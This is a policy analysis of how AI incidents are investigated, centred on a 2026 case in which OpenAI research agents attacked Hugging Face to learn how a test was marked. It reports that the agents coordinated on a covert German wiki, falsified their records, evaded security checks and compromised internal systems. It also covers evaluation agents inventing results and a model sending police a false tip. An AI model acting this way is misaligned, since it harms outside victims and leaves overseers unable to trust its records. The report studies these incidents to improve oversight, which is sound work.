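OpenAI chose the first transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, by searching for signs of intrusion. This was a sensible way to find an attack, but it could easily miss other things the agents were doing. The researchers asked for more during the first visit, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the message board. The copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

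On 3 August they sent OpenAI an optional proposal for a much broader set of records. OpenAI replied that assembling those records would take much more time, and chose to continue with the existing ones as long as the report described their limits.

During the second visit, the researchers tested how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and tried to trace those 15 to the agents that had written them. They traced three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected the transcripts of every agent that a simple search could connect to the board and invited the researchers back for a third visit.

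When they repeated the test on the fuller set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages whose authors were in the set could plausibly be as low as 95%.

The extra days changed the findings. If the visit had ended on 31 July, the report would have been based on less than a third of the activity, which the company under investigation had selected. The researchers didn't discover until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their records. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming a gap in its data and filling most of it. But the researchers had no right to a second or third visit, so each depended on a new invitation.

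The report came out on 26 August, 28 days after the agreement. The researchers spent six of those days on site. Much of the rest went on assembling records, writing, and four rounds of comments or redactions from OpenAI, so a roster operator that measured only how quickly an expert arrived would miss most of the delay.

### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July. It told the researchers that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later, so *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the scope as roughly a week, which fairly describes the evidence.

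The dates excluded two important developments. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The later compromises also weaken the evidence from within the period, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by then agents had gained access that might have let them alter it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had made important changes, but they could not rule it out.

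The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. This proved useful because many of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, which gave the agents assigned to them a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

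The researchers could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes were also out of scope. The report therefore contains little evidence about whether the same thing could happen again.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some figures, such as the number of agents it had launched, and some context about how the research model was trained and used. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They say OpenAI made no other redactions that were important to their conclusions.

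METR's own list of the access that a thorough investigation needs, as The Decoder summarises it, shows how far this one fell short:

| Access on METR's list | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Nearly complete transcripts by the third visit |
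| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it also prevented anyone from testing why the model had done so. Once the immediate danger had passed, OpenAI could have let the researchers run the model under supervision on isolated machines.

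The visit produced a detailed account of what the agents did and how they explained it to themselves, but it was not a root-cause investigation. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it recommends narrower early ones to establish basic facts sooner. The visit went well by that narrower standard.

### Using an AI model to read the records

The message board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts were a bigger problem because many ran to millions of tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they contained 2.6 billion tokens. Someone reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all.

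The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified messages and wrote summaries. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough in principle for a model to read the whole collection in under seven minutes. OpenAI also had to switch off safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, which had been interfering with the analysis. An outside expert with an ordinary account would not have had the higher limit or been allowed to work without those safeguards.

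Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis agents they used in this method made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that other errors remain.

The analysis agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive act against Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. When the researchers asked another to review the case, it suggested the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the act. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The report may therefore make the agents' conduct seem more innocent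 than it was, or their teamwork more impressive.

A more troubling possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled the researchers. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found no specific case of lying but were not confident they would have noticed one. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI would presumably have had to send its confidential records to a competitor.

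These caveats apply to some findings more than others. The researchers could check some of the machine's work against known answers. For example, most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so the researchers estimated the times from nearby clues. When they tested this method on about 139,000 actions with known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time. The test favoured periods with many clues, but OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions as a separate check. The researchers had no such check for an agent's motives, or for whether a summary had left out the most important event.

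Some of the counts are also minimums. A search for falsified records found 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts, but missed several that the researchers already knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour altogether.

The method saved a great deal of reading, but the analysis agents still produced well over a thousand pages for people to read. The researchers ran 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the full set of transcripts, and did not have time to absorb much of the output from three of them. One of the three was for agents evading security checks, so the published examples of that behaviour come from the earlier, smaller set. More people could have read more of this material in the same six days.

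### What the visit achieved

The investigation's clearest achievement was to correct the public account of the agents' motive. The researchers found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be marked, and already had a general way to produce the answers. Press reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, acknowledged that it had described the attack wrongly until the investigation. The correction matters for prevention because a company that believed the first account might secure its answers without addressing the agents' incentive to cheat.

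The researchers also established how many agents took part and how they worked together. OpenAI based its own report partly on their findings. The researchers call the exercise an excellent precedent, praise the staff who answered their questions, and argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable.

The outsiders are judging their own work, and nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have found without them. OpenAI's investigators had more time and better access than they did. But the company first selected transcripts that covered less than a third of the activity, and it assembled the fuller set after outsiders asked how complete the first one was. Their questions plausibly improved OpenAI's understanding as well as the public's.

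The visit came more than two weeks after the attack ended, too late to help stop it. Hugging Face had needed help containing the attack on 11 July, when it was growing quickly and OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that Wildeford compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

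The comparison is partly right. The researchers did have only days, and an air accident investigator doesn't usually need the airline's permission to return. But the claim about wreckage is too strong. OpenAI eventually supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts, and it says that it encrypted the research model, not that it deleted it. Some evidence was lost when OpenAI replaced an internal system on 6 July and erased the messages that agents had left there, but it did this to fix a security problem, several days before the attack on Hugging Face. For the researchers, though, there was little practical difference between a deleted model and one they were not allowed to run.

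David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on developers for access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. He wanted "dozens of properly independent people" to have as much time and access as they needed.

The researchers concede part of this. They write that they knew a damaging report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which decisions this influenced, so Krueger's concern is well supported even if every published finding is correct.

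Some of OpenAI's restrictions are defensible. The transcripts contained trade secrets and details of weaknesses in other companies' systems. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Requiring outsiders to work on the premises is a sensible precaution. Excluding questions about training or planned fixes is much harder to justify on these grounds, because the researchers could have studied them in the same building under the same confidentiality rules.

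The terms also have to be compared with a possible alternative, in which OpenAI published its own report and invited nobody. A demand for full independence might have led to that outcome, so the researchers were anxious not to discourage the next invitation. This argument no longer holds if a law or binding agreement gives investigators access that the developer cannot withdraw.

A later dispute raised doubts about the staff outside investigators rely on. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the employees had mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, feared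 OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

That had not happened by November. METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it was one of four groups that signed agreements on 16 November to place evaluators inside the company. But the former employees also warned of a chilling effect on their colleagues. If staff become afraid to talk to outsiders, the right to interview them will be much less useful. The facts of the dismissals are still disputed, so this is more a risk to plan for than an established effect.

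### Other investigations in 2026

People came to investigate AI incidents in 2026 in several ways. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood, developers and victims examined their own records, and volunteers worked from public evidence.

| Case | Who investigated | Who chose them | Access | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, agents' behaviour | Three researchers from METR and Redwood | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine staff and one of the two models | 91-page report, with redactions |
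| Hugging Face attack, the developer's side | OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own systems and staff | 38-page technical report |
| Hugging Face attack, the victim's side | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own systems | Forensic analysis and timeline |
| Agents' use of a German wiki | The Nightingale collective | Nobody; they acted on their own | Wiki pages, edits and signs of who had visited | Report on more than 15,000 edits |
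| 44 incidents at major developers | METR | METR, with the companies' cooperation | Internal models and non-public information | *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 |

The three accounts of the Hugging Face attack complement one another. Hugging Face could count about 17,600 actions against its systems but could not see the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months in less depth, according to The Indian Express. The outside researchers studied a short period closely. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no remit to check its claims, so neither report confirmed the other, though both appeared on the same day.

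The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, investigated an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, as a message board for about two months. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities connected to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that its employees had found out. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The collective needed no permission and accepted no redactions, but it had to infer what OpenAI knew from traces on the site. With access to OpenAI's records, it might have found out in a few hours.

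METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the *Frontier Risk Report* before any of the companies faced an emergency. The report's 44 incidents included agents breaking out of test environments and inventing results. Working with several companies lets investigators see whether a behaviour is peculiar to one developer, a question the Hugging Face terms excluded. The report still depended on what the companies were willing to share.

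Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents during the summer. An outside investigator would have needed more than an agreement with Anthropic, because its incident involved an evaluation partner too.

### What a roster would have changed

A list of vetted experts would have made little difference to how quickly OpenAI found help, because it already knew whom to call. The people it called began work on the day they agreed terms. The delays came from incomplete records and repeated negotiations over access, which a list would not have fixed.

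Standard terms attached to a roster could have helped more. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to provide every transcript that a simple search could link to an incident, the researchers might have had the fuller set on their first visit instead of 15 days after it ended. OpenAI would also have had to prepare, because it said the records took a long time to assemble. The terms could also have given the investigators a right to return, limited redactions to genuine secrets and settled when they could run a model under quarantine. A developer might refuse to sign, but it would have to do so before an incident, when it had less to hide.

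A roster could also have supplied more people. Three researchers spent six days each, or 18 days of work in total, on one of the year's most serious incidents. METR and Redwood gave more of their time to a planned exercise, the October test of OpenAI's monitoring, which took two people three weeks, or about 30 working days. Four or five more investigators could have read the neglected search results and checked more of the AI model's summaries. However, OpenAI would have had to agree to admit them, and they would have spent part of a short visit learning how the records worked.

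Even more people would be needed if two incidents happened at once. Between late September and early November, METR also published an evaluation of an Anthropic model, testimony to the US Senate and reviews of two parts of an Anthropic risk report. This small organisation was serving several developers, and a second attack in August could have forced it to choose between them. OpenAI found experts quickly, but that is therefore weak evidence that the next company would too.

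It is also a favourable case. OpenAI is a large developer with long-standing contacts in AI safety, and the public knows about the investigation because OpenAI allowed it. A smaller developer that looked for help and found none might leave no public record.

Help in early July might have been more useful than additional help in August. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage at OpenAI, and staff opened a security investigation the next day. They paused some evaluations, fixed the vulnerability they had found, and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. A transcript shows that agents were already using a message board by 26 June. A specialist in agent behaviour who read it in the first week of July might have recognised a problem that a security fix would not solve. This is speculative, and OpenAI had such specialists on its own staff. But a roster could make it easier to get a second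 opinion when an incident is only suspected, perhaps through an hour's telephone call.

The wiki is the strongest case for a roster. Its moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and an agent responded by telling the others where to find a backup. The moderators ran a quiet website and had little reason to expect a swarm of AI agents. An expert could have helped them immediately, because the site belonged to its community and the pages were public. The account names would have pointed the expert to OpenAI. If the company did not yet know, a call in June would have warned it about this behaviour weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the moderators would have had to know about the roster, and the expert would have needed a contact at OpenAI who was obliged to answer.

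## What official plans for AI incidents provide

None of the main official plans for AI incidents gives a government a list of AI experts to send to a developer or a victim. American agencies have mostly written guidance for organisations to follow with their own staff. China and Australia have added AI to their general emergency planning. The European Union has a panel of independent experts, which comes closest to a roster. Most of these arrangements are too new for anyone to know how well they work, so the documents only show what governments intend.

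### What the White House asked for in 2025

In a short passage on incident response, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) tells NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that incident response teams have standards, methods and equipment suited to AI, such as "fly-away kits" (portable sets of tools that responders take to a site). It also calls for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. The revised playbooks would require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI officers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models.

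The administration assumed that response teams already exist and need to learn about AI. The passage does not create a roster or provide funding. A fly-away kit would help a responder copy logs, but it could not run a leading AI model, which needs racks of specialised chips. The responder would still depend on the developer's machines, as the METR and Redwood researchers did at OpenAI.

The administration's plan also asked agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but to evaluate models rather than to respond to incidents. CAISI has since built some of the capacity an incident response would need. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let government evaluators test their models before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it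 versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

The taskforce is the closest thing to a roster in the American documents. The government already employs its members, and some developers have agreed to work with them. But Edwards describes only testing, and an agreement to test a model doesn't necessarily entitle anyone to read incident logs or interview the staff involved.

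NIST has responded to its instructions mainly by writing guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, describes plans for more. Writing guidance is normal work for a standards agency, but it leaves open who would supply the experts.

### Outside help in the October practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices concern control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being told to. The agencies leave the organisation that trains or evaluates the agent in charge of the response.

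Outsiders still have several roles, as summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA show:

| Outside party | Role the agencies recommend | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors and evaluators | Assess controls, monitoring and incident detection | Prepare |
| AI models from another model family | Cross-check key facts about the incident, alongside human verification | Respond |
| Responders at affected organisations | Receive timelines and transcripts | Report |
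| NIST and NSA | Receive voluntary reports on incidents and near-misses | Report |
| Independent forensic auditors | Audit the evidence | Report |

The advice to work with independent evaluators could speed up a response the most. An operator that follows it will know at least one outside group before an incident, as OpenAI did in July, but will still have to agree with that group on access. National Law Review's account of each practice includes no on-call arrangement with outside experts and no government team that an operator can request.

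The advice on cross-checking addresses a weakness in METR and Redwood's investigation, which relied on a model that had been involved in the attack. An operator could follow the advice by running an openly available model on its own machines, which would avoid sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. That model might be less capable, so people would still have to check important findings.

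When operators report voluntarily, the agencies want them to focus on what the agent did without authorization and why. This assumes the operator can find out why. OpenAI employs many people who could try, but a small evaluation company might have none. The government would learn from the report, but the operator is not assured of help in return.

Writing in TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga criticises the practices for neglecting victims. He says four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and estimates that the total is probably above 80. In about half of the cases, the agent reached an outside party, which would mean around 15 of the disclosed cases and more than 40 of his estimated total. His company sells security services, so the higher figure needs independent confirmation. But he is right that the practices are not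 aimed at victims. Those he lists include Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and none was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected.

The agencies tell operators to notify victims and share records with the victims' responders. Hugging Face had staff who could use such records, but the German wiki probably had none.

### The NIST workshop and its community of interest

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) puts attendance at the May workshop at more than 400 people. It announced the agency's report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November. The report summarises participants' views on current practice and its gaps, so it is good evidence of what practitioners worry about but weaker evidence of how often those problems occur.

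NIST plans to set up an SI Incident Management Community of Interest. MeriTalk reports that members would identify new problems, exchange lessons and inform future publications, perhaps with the help of workshops and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. NIST has set no deadlines for any of its planned work.

This community could be a good place to recruit for a roster, but it would not be one itself, because joining a discussion group doesn't commit anyone to help in a crisis or show that they are able to. Exercises would let organisers see what each member can do, and developers would meet outside specialists before they needed their help. Someone would still have to vet the volunteers and arrange their release from work and their pay.

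The participants' recommendations on contracts are more relevant to access. ExecutiveGov reports that model developers, cloud companies, resellers and other vendors may control the records of an incident and the means of fixing it. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence. A hospital with such a contract could call in an expert and require the vendor to hand over its logs. But a company attacked by an agent it never bought has no contract to rely on.

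Participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A roster would worsen this conflict because an outsider would be reading the records. Operators could decide beforehand which records an expert may see and which they must redact, at least for their own customers.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement of its rules, especially those on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. A European Commission regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Under Article 68 of the act, the Commission selects them for their current scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. They must also declare their interests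 publicly.

Article 69 of the EU AI Act lets EU countries call on the scientific panel's experts to support their own enforcement work, and the countries may have to pay fees for this. Panel members are not salaried, so the panel is closer to a pool of experts with no guaranteed work than to a standing team.

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send a reasoned warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The panel doesn't need a developer's invitation or a victim's request, but the Commission decides what to do next.

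One option is to evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do this. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Unlike the researchers at OpenAI, the EU therefore has a right of access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

The Commission could in principle appoint a panel member to examine a model after an incident, but the panel is poorly suited to emergencies. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, and the act neither sets a response time nor puts members on call. A victim cannot request an expert. The act's rules on general-purpose models also apply mainly to models that a provider places on the EU market, so they might not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the agents in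 the Hugging Face attack.

The experts would also arrive as part of an enforcement process that could end in a fine, so a developer's staff might be less candid with them than with someone sent to help. The independence rule excludes people working for developers, who probably know most about how these models fail, but it avoids the conflicts of interest that would come with a roster full of competitors' employees.

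If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve might be more useful at first than the panel's experts, because its companies can repair the hospital's systems without access to the model. If the panel's experts later investigated why the agent did it, the two groups would need a way to share evidence.

### China, Australia and Japan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the policy charity Good Ancestors write in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that China's national guidelines also define severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. They call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

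Chinese officials have a reason to prepare for AI incidents because the national plan includes such incidents, and severity levels may help officials decide quickly how seriously to treat an event. Neither provides anyone who can work out why a model misbehaved. Grundy and Sadler don't mention a Chinese team of AI experts, though they present China as an example to follow and would have had good reason to mention one. There are separate proposals for Chinese companies to call in outside experts.

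Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents through its existing crisis management framework, which assigns each type of hazard to a minister and a coordinating department. The framework has no category for AI, and Grundy and Sadler fear that officials would treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident. They argue that this would bring in the wrong people if, for example, someone had used a model for guidance on making a biological weapon and nobody had breached a computer system.

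One proposal is a dedicated plan under which the Australian government would get to know AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts in advance. Australia's National Coordination Mechanism, which brings together the organisations needed in a crisis, could then convene them quickly. The plan would also settle who can authorise steps such as restricting access to a model. It would do much of the early work of connecting the government with experts, but it would not create a roster unless the experts and their employers also agreed to terms.

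One of the cases on the Mitiga executive's list is the breach of the Medicare portal run by Services Australia. A separate AI plan might have changed little there, because an intrusion into a government website fits the cyber category well enough. A bigger obstacle was that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and no plan could have brought in experts before the government knew about it.

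Japan's official AI safety institute, Japan AISI, writes its guidance for policymakers and for organisations that deploy AI, including their senior managers and computer security response teams. Like the American agencies, it mainly expects organisations to respond with people they already have.

Few countries appear to be much further ahead. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess 24 countries. It identifies particularly clear gaps in incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near-misses. The survey could miss a government's classified response team, but developers and victims who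 did not know about the team could not ask for its help.

### Reporting an incident and responding to it

Laws on AI incidents have so far focused on reporting. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, lists California, New York and the EU as requiring it, although New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. The Future Society argues that "reporting is not response", because no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

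NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also treat these as separate activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help them learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. Neither requires the recipient of the information to send anyone.

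Even if a developer reports an incident on the day it happens, the authority still needs someone who can judge the report, a way to get that person released from other work, and permission to examine the developer's records. If it has none of these, it can do little with the time gained by faster reporting. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. This would shorten the delay in reporting without affecting the later delays.

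A response still depends on someone reporting the incident, and a late report can ruin it. The Mitiga executive notes that organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. An organisation that did so and was notified after 84 days would have six days to save its earliest records. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then such logs would have been gone for about a month. An expert who took the six to eight weeks that UNHCR tells its offices to expect would be too late in both cases. A telephone call on the day of the notice could still save the evidence in the 84-day case.

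An incident report could also activate a roster if the authority receiving it had the power to call an expert as soon as it suspected a serious incident. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, lists incident response as one of three capacities the federal government needs to build, along with awareness of emerging risks and policymaking that can adapt to them. Senator Edward Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would still need specialists to do the technical work.

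### Incidents that move faster than people

Participants at the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Craig Porter, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, says in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that an AI system might already have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. According to MeriTalk, NIST's report concludes that response procedures designed for conventional software may "fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

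The speed of an attack is a serious objection to using a roster for containment. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted against its systems would average about four a minute over three full days. An expert who left 72 hours after a request, as CANADEM promises for its humanitarian staff, would have left after the attack ended. Even a specialist helping by phone would have needed time to understand what was happening.

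In the October practices, the agencies partly accept the objection. They recommend that operators shut down affected agents automatically and pause similar ones, which requires people to write the rules and test the mechanism beforehand. Outside experts could help with those tests by looking for ways an agent might disable its monitor, or for an essential service that would fail if the operator shut down every agent at once.

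But many AI incidents last much longer than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for about two months, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. Although the agents acted quickly, people were so slow to notice that an expert who could have recognised the activity in its first week would have had plenty of time to help.

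Much of the work after containment also happens at human speed. Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it left behind, which could include software packages that other people have installed, new access rights or notes for other agents. Victims have to find these and revoke any credentials the agent obtained. The developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim without security staff may need outside help even after the developer has shut everything down.

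Investigators then have to establish what happened and why, which involves interviewing staff and checking whatever AI tools conclude from the records.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to restart the agents. The October practices advise operators to do so only when they have checked that the strengthened controls work and senior leaders are then satisfied with the risk. The agents are idle by now, so their speed no longer matters. The main pressure to decide quickly comes from the money and research the operator loses each day, which may tempt it to accept a weak explanation of what went wrong. An expert who arrived a week after the incident would be too late to help contain it, but could still advise against restarting.

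## The US study of AI surge capacity and its proposed reserve corps

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), O'Brien, Williams and colleagues examined how quickly the US government could hire outside experts for an AI crisis that threatened national security. They concluded that the government has too few specialists of its own and that bringing in others would take months. Their most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, which would vet, clear and train outside experts before a crisis.

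The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published the study, and its co-authors include staff of Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. The legal analysis is the more reliable part, because readers can check it against the statutes and regulations. Much of the rest comes from interviews with practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profits. These interviews are good evidence that an obstacle exists but weak evidence of how many people it stops. The study does not give the number of people interviewed, and several claims about security clearances come from a single expert.

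O'Brien and colleagues prefer temporary experts partly because of cost. The government would need hundreds of specialists to prepare for every kind of crisis, and federal pay limits probably prevent it from hiring them at market rates. AI also changes quickly, so people who work on the newest models are likely to know things that long-serving officials don't.

### Eight kinds of expert

The researchers asked AI security practitioners to suggest possible crises. They kept the seven that were plausible within two to five years, gave the federal government a clear role, and could be handled substantially better with AI experts working under federal coordination. In one, a company's model identifies the gaps in American satellite coverage from public sources. In another, a foreign state has planted a hidden trigger in an AI system that defends the power grid, and the system begins to ignore certain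 attacks. Because the researchers chose crises that needed experts, the scenarios illustrate what the experts would do but can't be used to estimate how often they would be called.

The study divides the experts into eight categories and assigns some of them to each scenario. The last column below counts those assignments.

| Category | Example of work in a crisis | Scenarios, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
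| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a stolen model can do | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Find out why a model conceals its reasoning | 6 |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Stop several agents from colluding | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Trace a model's use of computing power and shut it down | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Find and remove a hidden trigger | 4 |
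| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated training data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's controls against official standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Block prompts that get around a model's safeguards | 0 |

A small roster could reasonably begin with evaluators, since every scenario requires them. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together, is also a reason to have a separate category for multi-agent behaviour.

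The lower counts are less reliable. No scenario lists application-layer experts, although one begins when someone gets around a model's safeguards to design a pathogen. An appendix adds a ninth category, security engineering, which includes storing a model's weights securely. No scenario lists that either, although one involves the theft of weights. O'Brien and colleagues call the list a starting point, and an operator that used it to set recruitment targets could fail to recruit people it needed.

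Some crises would require knowledge of two fields. Interviewees said that people with world-class expertise in both AI and either biology or cybersecurity are extremely rare. Such people can also translate between specialists who know only one of the fields, which is useful because teams usually take longer to develop a common technical language than a crisis lasts.

### Where the experts work

CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, had just over 20 staff when the study appeared. The Energy Department's national laboratories, the National Security Agency and several defence bodies also employ AI specialists. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some soon left.

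Interviewees said the government had no comprehensive list of AI security specialists with clearances. GAO found in 2023 that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its AI workforce. The government may therefore have more experts than it can find, and one interviewee thought this was true of the national laboratories. So the study's first recommendation is for each agency to inventory its experts, which would be cheap and would not need a new law.

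The finding that most experts work outside government is still very likely right. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, far more than CAISI does. CNAS also says advanced technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies. But nobody has counted the people who could respond to a crisis, and O'Brien and colleagues call any map of them a best guess.

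Experts at federally funded research centres, such as RAND and MITRE, would be the easiest outsiders to bring in. Many already have clearances, and their employers exist partly to serve the government. However, these centres cannot supply enough people on their own. University researchers have fewer financial ties to developers, but they are scattered across many institutions and less used to urgent work. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research have relevant skills but few staff. Some independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so an official who screens applicants by qualifications might reject them.

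Researchers at AI companies have the most experience with the newest models but are the hardest to recruit. The best paid earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries don't exceed six figures. Many are foreign nationals, who can't hold a US security clearance.

### Three routes into federal service

O'Brien and colleagues looked for ways to hire people without the usual competition, and selected three.

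| | Personnel exchange | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can come | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Anyone with the expertise | Usually anyone, depending on the category |
| Main restriction | Excludes for-profit companies | May not do regular employees' work | Time limits, some very short |
| Who pays | Agency and lender agree | Agency, unless the expert waives pay | Agency |
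| Usual time to hire | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Depends on the agency's internal review | Weeks or months |

The exchanges operate under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. An agency and the institution lending the expert can divide the salary as they like, so an expert might cost the government nothing. But the act excludes independent researchers and for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations, which have a declared social purpose. The lender can also end the loan at any time, so a university could withdraw its expert when a crisis begins.

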